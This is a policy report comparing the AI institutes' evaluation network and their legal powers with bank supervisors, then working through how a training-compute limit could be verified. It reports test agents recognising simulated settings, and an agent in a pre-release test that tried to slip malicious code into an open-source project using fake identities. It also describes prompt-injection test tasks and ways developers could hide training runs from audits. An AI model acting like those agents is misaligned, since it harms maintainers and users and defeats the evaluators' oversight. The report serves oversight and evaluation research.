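The AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union cooperate in a network that runs joint tests of AI models and publishes advice on testing. The network has no central body above the national institutes, whereas euro area bank supervisors have the ECB above them. The joint tests have shown that even friendly institutes can get quite different scores from the same model. The members have made some progress in reducing those differences but have not agreed on any limit to enforce.

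### From the Seoul summit to a new name

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Most of them went on to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership was unchanged when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

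In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The network has published three joint tests:

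| Test | Subject | Models | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mathematics, reading, 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking skills | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking | Not named | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |

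### One model, three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the 2024 pilot just before the network's first meeting. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) recounts how they gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met every week to compare notes. Two of the tests gave these scores:

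| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. These programs can mark a correct answer wrong if the model runs out of space or writes the answer in an unexpected format. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

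The gap on the reading test was harder to close, because it came from deliberate choices. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one.

If an agreement had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on this test, the United States would have concluded that Llama 3.1 needed them, while Britain and Singapore would have concluded that it did not. The American and British teams each reported a margin of error below half a point, but those margins cover chance variation, not the effect of the choice of instructions. The Basel Committee found a similar spread in 2013 when it asked banks to assess the same borrowers.

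The institutes also worked well as a network in the pilot, tracing a discrepancy to particular settings within weeks. But nothing depended on the scores. If they had determined whether a company could release a model, the company's home institute might have been slower to hand over its code.

### Disagreements over what counts as harmful

Singapore and Japan led the language test, whose results the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages from French to Telugu. Most were attempts to get a model to help with a crime, a privacy violation or copyright theft, or to ignore its instructions. Singapore ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the responses as acceptable or unacceptable.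 Staff at the institutes then graded responses in their own languages.

Human graders rated an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The automated grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then provided the harmful information.

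Human graders also disagreed with one another. A French grader and an English grader reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Canada, which graded the Cantonese responses, pointed out that some prompts made no sense under its law. One prompt treated a T. S. Eliot poem as protected by copyright, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Any rule against "harmful" output would face the same difficulty, whereas a cap on training compute would at least mean the same thing in every language.

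Japan and Australia also ran the tests on their own systems, in Japanese and Mandarin, to find out whether the technical set-up affected the results. In Japan's run, attempts to make one of the models ignore its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of that weakness.

Meanwhile, Britain led a test of hacking skills, running Mistral Large on a public set of tasks and one that France had developed. This time the members agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model and used the same software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the pilot.

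### Testing agents

In July 2025 the members moved on to agents, AI systems that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out a task. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so the agents could do no real damage. Some tasks were malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

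The two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures partly reflect a lack of ability, because a model also failed if it could not complete an innocent task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. The samples were also small, so a difference of 2 percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

Depending on the language, one of the two automated graders disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Agents also sometimes noticed that the situation was artificial. One invented personal details for a Social Security application, then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. This awareness is a more serious problem for verification than faulty grading, which people can correct, because it is hard to tell how a model that recognises a test would behave outside it.

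Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran two models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected the results most. Doubling the models' text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary of the test, identifies it as Model F.

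Some members may be unable to check such results for themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of each institute's role in the three tests. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three, and the leaders always ran the models. The record contains no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them.

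Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation, and Canada may have chosen this role. But an institute that runs no models has to take other members' results on trust. That would be a much bigger drawback if the results were used to decide whether a country was keeping an agreement. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test published by October 2026.

### The 2026 guide to evaluation

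In February 2026 the members set out what they had agreed on in San Diego. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before running it
- document their methods so that others can repeat the test
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance
- check the quality of their results
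- report each test separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- estimate the uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use
- consider different languages and cultures.

All this is sensible but general. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators that the members completed in July, is more specific. Much of its advice applies to problems that came up in the joint tests. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the hosting company and every setting, keep complete logs, and compare automated grades with human ones on a sample of responses.

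The guide also covers elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. An evaluator who keeps rewriting the instructions until the model does well may end up with instructions that suit only the questions in that test. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into separate sets, so that practice on the same questions does not inflate the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 150 to improve the instructions and the remaining 47 only for the final score. Dividing the questions would not have closed the gap on the pilot's reading test, because one team could still put more effort into its instructions than another.

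The guide covers only automated model tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out studies of how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task. A rule against releasing models that would help someone build a biological weapon would depend heavily on such studies. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

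The institutes also listed five open questions in February, and by July individual institutes had published papers on three of them. France's institute addresses how to prioritise, and suggests working out which decision a test will inform, then starting with a cheap version. Canada's addresses how much to publish, and favours openness except about details that would help someone misuse a model. Singapore's discusses how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. The other two questions are how flexible report templates should be and whether a test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. Governments would need to answer the last question before setting a limit, because a score is a poor basis for a ban unless there is reason to think that models scoring above it are dangerous.

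### What is missing compared with finance

The network has built parts of the first stage of the cycle that bank regulators use, and very little of the rest:

| Stage | Basel Committee | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Minimum capital ratios | Advice on how to test, with no limit on models |
| National implementation | Members commit to put the standard into national law | Voluntary guidance for outside evaluators |
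| Peer review | Officials assess another member's rules | Joint tests of models, with no assessment of members |
| Publication | A grade for each country | Test reports, with no grades for countries |

The joint tests are closer to the Basel Committee's 2013 comparison of banks' calculations than to its peer reviews. They can show that two institutes measure differently, but they are not designed to detect whether an institute is being lenient with a company from its own country.

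Members have also avoided judging the models. In the language test they did not disclose which scores belonged to which model, and in the agent test they did not name the models at all. In 2025 they warned against reading the results as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release. This was reasonable given the small samples and unreliable graders. But to verify a limit, a network would have to name the model and say whether it complied.

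### The new name as a retreat or as groundwork

The new name can be read as a retreat from safety, partly because of its timing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network then dropped "safety" from its name too. The British announcement emphasises trust, adoption, jobs and growth, and the 2026 guide presents evaluation largely as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI. A body with this mission seems very unlikely to tell a member that one of its companies must stop training a model.

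On the more favourable view, measurement has to come first. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the change as a move from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable methods. The pilot supports this view, because a limit based on a test score is unworkable while the scores of three allied institutes can differ by more than nine points. There is also a precedent in finance, where the Basel Committee's work on comparing capital ratios came years before the 1988 minimum.

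Both views can be right. The members' technical work would be useful for verifying a limit whatever their motives, and it may be easier to continue under a neutral name. But that minimum also needed Britain and the United States to push for it. Better measurement alone will not produce a similar minimum for AI, and the network's 2025 and 2026 documents do not propose a limit.

### China outside the network

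China belongs to the Basel Committee, the FSB and IOSCO, but not to the network of AI institutes. It did sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, along with the United States, Britain and the EU, and its officials met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

China has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese organisations launched in February 2025. It includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, whereas the British institute is part of a government ministry, so it is less clearly able to make commitments on the state's behalf.

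Chinese leaders have put more effort into a forum of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China would have far more influence over a body it helped design than over a network founded largely by the United States and its allies.

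The network tests Chinese-language safeguards without a Chinese institute. In the 2025 language test, Australia graded the Mandarin responses and Canada graded the Cantonese ones. A Chinese institute could join such a test at little risk to either side, because the models were open and most of the questions came from public sets. Checking compliance with a limit would require much more, because each side would want evidence about unreleased models from the other's companies.

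## The legal powers of AI institutes compared with those of bank supervisors

A bank that refuses to show its supervisor its records can lose its licence. In most countries, an AI company can refuse the national AI institute's requests without breaking any law. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models since August 2026. These differences affect any network of regulators, because foreign officials who review a member's work can see only the evidence that member was able to collect.

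### What a bank supervisor can do

*The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) lists the powers that the Basel Committee expects a bank supervisor to have. They start with licensing. Only licensed firms may take deposits from the public, and the licensing authority examines a firm's owners, managers, business plan and starting capital before granting a licence.

Once a bank is open, the supervisor should have full access to its board, staff, premises and records, including records held by outside service providers. It can demand data at regular intervals or at any time. It has to check the data, either by examining the bank on site or through outside experts, and it can punish a bank for misreporting. A bank must tell its supervisor in advance about any substantial change in its activities.

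A bank supervisor that finds a problem can restrict the bank's business, withhold approval for new activities, stop payments to shareholders, impose fines, replace managers and revoke the licence. The Basel Committee wants the supervisor to step in before the bank falls below a legal minimum. The supervisor should also be free from government and industry interference, and have enough money to hire skilled staff and buy the technology it needs. Not every country meets all of these standards. The Swiss supervisor, for instance, could not fine Credit Suisse.

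American law shows how some of these powers work in practice. Under *Title 12—Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code, a regulator that believes a bank is breaking the law, or is about to, can serve a notice of charges. A hearing follows 30 to 60 days later. If the regulator proves its case, it can order the bank to stop and to repair the damage, and the order normally takes effect after another 30 days. Fines start at up to $5,000 a day and rise to $25,000 a day if, for example, the violation is part of a pattern. (Regulators adjust these statutory amounts for inflation.) A year of violations at the second rate would cost

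365 × $25,000 = $9.1 million,

which is little for a large bank. A third tier, for knowing violations, goes much higher. The regulator can also ban a manager from the whole banking industry, and the federal deposit insurer can end a bank's insurance, without which few banks could attract ordinary savers.

U.S. bank regulators can examine a bank without suspecting wrongdoing. The law, as reproduced by the FDIC, requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small banks. Examiners can question people under oath, according to the U.S. Code (2021).

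### How the AI bodies compare

The table shows the bank supervisor first and then the main AI bodies as of December 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Sees models before release | Can demand information | Can stop a release | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor | Banking law | Not applicable, but a bank needs a licence to open | Yes | Not applicable, but it can block new activities or close the bank | Yes |
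| EU AI Office | AI Act | Developers must report the most advanced models but need no approval | Yes | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unit of a ministry | If the company agrees | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unit of a standards agency | If the company agrees | No | No | No |
| South Korea's institute | AI Basic Act | If the company agrees | No, but the science ministry can | No, but the ministry can order a company to stop a violation | No, but the ministry can |
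| Institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada and France | No regulatory statute | If the company agrees | No | No | No |

The institutes in the last row were set up mainly for research and advice. Japan's is part of a public agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore's is based at a university. Canada's started with a budget of C$50 million over five years. France's brings together existing public laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency, and has no separate legal status. Japan passed a general AI law in 2025, but it contains no penalties for developers.

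South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows science ministry officials to demand documents, enter a company's premises and order it to correct a violation. This is close to what a bank supervisor can do, but the largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a company would hardly notice. The country's AI institute is part of a public electronics research centre and has none of these powers.

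### Britain's institute has access but no authority

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the best record of access to unreleased models. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give the institute their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The companies provide this access voluntarily. In a written answer in April 2026, published by Parallel Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence about risks to inform government decisions.

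The access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' anti-hacking filters switched off. eWeek reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented online identities to try to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

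A bank supervisor that found something as worrying could order the bank to stop, whereas AISI can only tell the company and the government, and publish its findings. In a Commons debate in May, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that the institute's testing of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Better tests alone would not have prevented this, because the institute has no power to block a model's release.

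The government has been reluctant to give AISI statutory powers. When asked about this in July 2025, a minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later, Narayan no longer ruled out legislation on testing, but the government had not committed to any.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called in July 2026 for a new regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. It also complained that AISI's technical work is disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A separate regulator would let AISI remain a partner that companies trust, though companies might share less with AISI if they expected the regulator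 to see everything. The campaign group ControlAI has gone further, drafting an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and create powers to monitor and restrict work leading to it.

### In the United States, the power lies elsewhere

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated. Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can also test models after release, according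 to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. CAISI is well regarded for its technical talent, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

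CAISI, the US institute, is not independent of the government. In April the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A bank supervisor treated this way would not meet the Basel Committee's principle that governments should not interfere with supervisors' work.

The federal government did block models in 2026, but it used a different law. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluation seems to have had little influence. The outcome depended more on a struggle between White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. The United States can therefore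 stop a model when it wants to, but it has no regular procedure linking test results to decisions. Foreign officials would need such a procedure to review how well the country enforces a limit.

President Trump signed an executive order that June allowing companies to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. The process resembles a Biden administration requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office, but it is voluntary, whereas the earlier one was mandatory (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The framework behind the order was still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and members of a regulatory network could not assess it without access.

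### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks of each company:

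- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It does leave open the option of putting the measures into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as completing most of the work.

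At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. But no deadline applies to the audits themselves, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

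The accord could still produce useful evidence. Its controls cover training, which tests of a finished model do not, and an auditor inside the company may see far more than CAISI does. But the company hires the auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. The FSB's reviewers had the same worry about auditors paid by Swiss banks, although those auditors reported to a public authority. The Basel Committee allows supervisors to use outside experts but not to delegate their responsibilities to them.

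### State laws and bills in Congress

Some American states have gone further than the federal government by making safety duties binding. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department also supervises banks, so some of its skills may be useful in overseeing AI developers. Illinois has also passed a law. CAISI enforces none of these laws, and a state cannot represent the United States in an international network.

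Several bills in Congress would strengthen CAISI, though not turn it into a supervisor:

| Bill | What it would do for CAISI | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put its current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million | New powers over companies, which it leaves to a study |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Authorise $100 million and let it license outside auditors of AI models | Any duty for companies to follow their auditors' advice |

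Both descriptions come from Transformer. The House Science Committee's version of the first bill (2026) makes even the study optional. A Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, also builds on voluntary standards and testing.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would make the biggest change by licensing auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor, and CAISI could presumably withdraw the licence of any auditor that was too lenient. That would address part of the weakness in the accord. But any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

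### The EU AI Office as the exception

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

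The Act does not require a licence, but a company must report a model to the Commission once it knows that the model will be among the most advanced, and must assess and reduce the risks the model could pose to society (European Commission, 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers must also document how much compute they used. A regulator checking a ceiling of 10^27 operations would want the same figure, so the EU already has part of the legal basis for verifying compliance with such a ceiling.

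*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that are meant to escalate. The office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the company to obey the rules, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

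Behind all three powers is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion refuses to reduce a serious risk. The largest possible fine is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The Commission can impose a fine for refusing to answer an information request, without having to prove that a model is dangerous, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

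A later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, did not change these powers but postponed other parts of the Act. The version that Christoph described in May also gave the office more duties, including sole supervision of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model. From 2 December 2026, the package bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

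Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff. The unit for the most advanced models is small. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Switzerland's financial supervisor has about 550 staff, and the FSB's reviewers still thought it needed more.

The office spent the year before it gained these powers in technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may be a better guide to what comes next. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. In January 2026 the Commission used the same law to investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, which shows that it is willing to take on an AI product but not how fast it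 can act. An AI company may release several new models in the time a case takes.

The AI Office differs from a bank supervisor in two important ways. The powers that Christoph lists do not include entering a laboratory to look for an unreported training run. They also depend on access to the European market, so a company could in principle avoid them by not offering its model in Europe. The AI Office is also not really a national institute, so the one member of the AI network with strong powers of its own is not an example of the network model. Like the ECB, the Office is a central body to which governments have transferred power, and the Commission fines companies directly instead of leaving this to 27 national regulators.

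### Whether voluntary access earns more cooperation

Defenders of voluntary testing usually argue that a company can obey a legal demand and still be unhelpful. It may send thousands of pages through its lawyers, or give testers only the version of a model that its customers use. Testers learn more if engineers explain how the model works and supply a version without its safeguards. They also need this help before release, when the company is busy and could easily find reasons to delay.

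The British experience supports this argument. Three leading developers share models with AISI even though it cannot compel them to, and AISI ran its July test without the companies' filters. The developers benefit because AISI finds flaws that they can fix. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all list several vulnerabilities that AISI found.

Those documents list none that CAISI found, although its testing is as voluntary as AISI's. Goodwill therefore can't be the only reason AISI has succeeded. Its larger budget and staff probably matter a good deal, and its closer ties to the rest of government may too. A well-funded institute with legal powers might do as well or better.

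Anthropic's dealings with the EU are also weak evidence that developers are more open with a friendly institute than with a regulator. The company launched Mythos in April 2026, and the Commission did not confirm an agreement on access until 1 June. But the Commission could not yet compel access in June, so this delay also happened under a voluntary arrangement. If anything, it shows that a government without such powers may have to wait until the company is ready.

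Companies also choose whether to take part. Narayan's list of developers that share models with AISI before release did not include Meta or xAI. Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. The Commission plans to use its powers to make refusal less attractive, by trusting signatories more and sending other companies more requests for information. Similarly, banks answer most of a supervisor's questions without a formal order because they know the supervisor could issue one.

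A limit on frontier AI would make voluntary cooperation much harder to sustain. Today a company that lets AISI test its model gets free expert advice and keeps control of the release. Under a limit, the same test could prevent the release, and a company close to a compute ceiling would gain nothing by volunteering its training records. The British and American arrangements also concentrate on what a model can do, which gives little indication of how much compute was used to train it.

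Voluntary access helps governments learn how to test models, and they would be unwise to give it up. But it is not a reliable way to verify that companies are observing a limit, because those with something to hide can refuse access. If the AI network tested applicants' legal powers as IOSCO does, the EU would qualify and South Korea might, through its ministry. The British and American institutes could not join until their legislatures gave them the necessary powers, even though American companies develop most of the leading models.

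## How a network would check a limit on AI training, step by step

Suppose legislatures gave their AI institutes the powers they now lack, and governments then agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence from the AI institute of the developer's home country. No such agreement exists, but the rule is simple enough that we can follow it from national law to a published review and ask at each stage whether an inspectorate would do better than a network.

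### Counting the operations

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it processes text split into tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. So, roughly,

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 10^12 (a trillion) parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens needs

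6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

and its developer would have to apply for a licence.

Officials can also work from the hardware. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 40% of a peak speed of 10^15. Together, 50,000 of these chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, and they reach the limit after

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

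The trillion-parameter model would take 69 days. One commenter in *the nature of llm algorithmic progress*, an online debate, argues that large training runs reach about the same share of their chips' peak speed as they did years ago. If so, an official who knows the type of chip, the number of chips and the dates of the run can make a decent estimate of the number of operations without seeing the model. The biggest likely error comes from the number format. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an official who assumed 16-bit when the run used 8-bit could miss half the operations.

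Several organisations hold records that bear on the calculation:

| Record | Who holds it | What an official can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | The developer | Operations, from the formula |
| Logs of computing jobs | The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips | Operations, from chips, speed and time |
| Chip sales and installations | Chip makers and data-centre operators | The most that anyone could have computed |
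| Electricity use | The utility and the data-centre operator | Whether a site was busy |

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts. A developer that lies about its model therefore has to make the lie match other companies' records, unless it also owns the data centre and the power plant.

### Writing the limit into national law

Each member would first put the limit into its own law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposes checking this through "jurisdictional certification". A new international organisation would certify states, not companies, if the states' oversight of AI met agreed standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those states.

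A network could have officials from other institutes do the certifying. The closest precedent in finance is FATF, but a trade ban is much harsher than a grey-listing. A ban would give governments a reason to comply that the Basel Committee's grades do not, but it would be very hard to use against the United States, whose companies develop most of the leading models and design most of the chips.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows more directly from Basel. Each national body would run the scheme at home, recognise the others' work and use a common reporting format. Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies that would run it has a mandate to collect such reports.

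Foreign reviewers would then compare each country's law with the agreed text, and small differences in wording could decide whether a model needs a licence. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. This developer would not need a licence under a law that counted only pretraining.

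The law would also have to cover models that a developer never releases. Mehta notes that the EU's AI Act leaves purely internal tools largely outside any formal regime. Military systems are a harder gap to close. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national AI rules frequently exempt defence and national security.

A network should manage this step about as well as an inspectorate, because reading a statute doesn't require a right of entry. It could still certify a good law that nobody enforces, which is also a problem with Basel grades.

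### What developers would declare

A developer would declare a large training run before starting it and hand over the logs afterwards. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such logs could contain. Dean and Larsen want to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but most of the same records would also work for checking a limit on training.

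In this scheme, a company logs every job on all its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours, the person responsible, and the code and data. It converts the different chips into a common unit, estimates how much capacity stood idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks them. Since the log is supposed to cover all the chips, a developer that wants to hide a training run has to disguise it as other work, such as serving customers, or use chips that are missing from the log.

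Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. A run that reaches the limit uses

50,000 chips × 58 days × 24 hours = about 70 million chip-hours.

Spread over a year, the run would take about 8,000 chips running continuously, or 6% of a fleet of 133,000. If an error of 6% means that 6% of a company's computing could go to undeclared uses, a company with more than 133,000 chips could hide the entire run within the error. The biggest developers have far more chips than that, so the audit would work better against mid-sized companies than against the few that matter most.

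Developers could also divide a training run so that each part stays below the limit. One might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, declare it finished, and later train it for another 6 × 10^25 under a new name. This need not look suspicious. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably continuing to train earlier models instead of always starting from scratch. The limit would therefore have to apply to all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier models it was built from. The rule would also have to specify whether a larger model's training counts when a small model learns from its output, a technique called distillation.

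If the second half ran in a rented data centre abroad, the home institute would have to ask its counterpart there for the logs. Securities regulators routinely make such requests under IOSCO's memorandum, but only once they suspect something. An inspectorate that received every country's logs would have an advantage here, because it could match the two halves without suspecting anything first. Inside a single company, it would rely on the same logs as the national institute and face the same 6%.

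### A home institute that protects its own companies

The home institute would next compare the declaration with the cloud company's logs, the chip records and the electricity use. The institute might be reluctant to check closely. Japan's bank supervisors were lenient with weak banks in the 1990s, and a government could have stronger reasons to protect an AI company that it considers vital to its economy or army.

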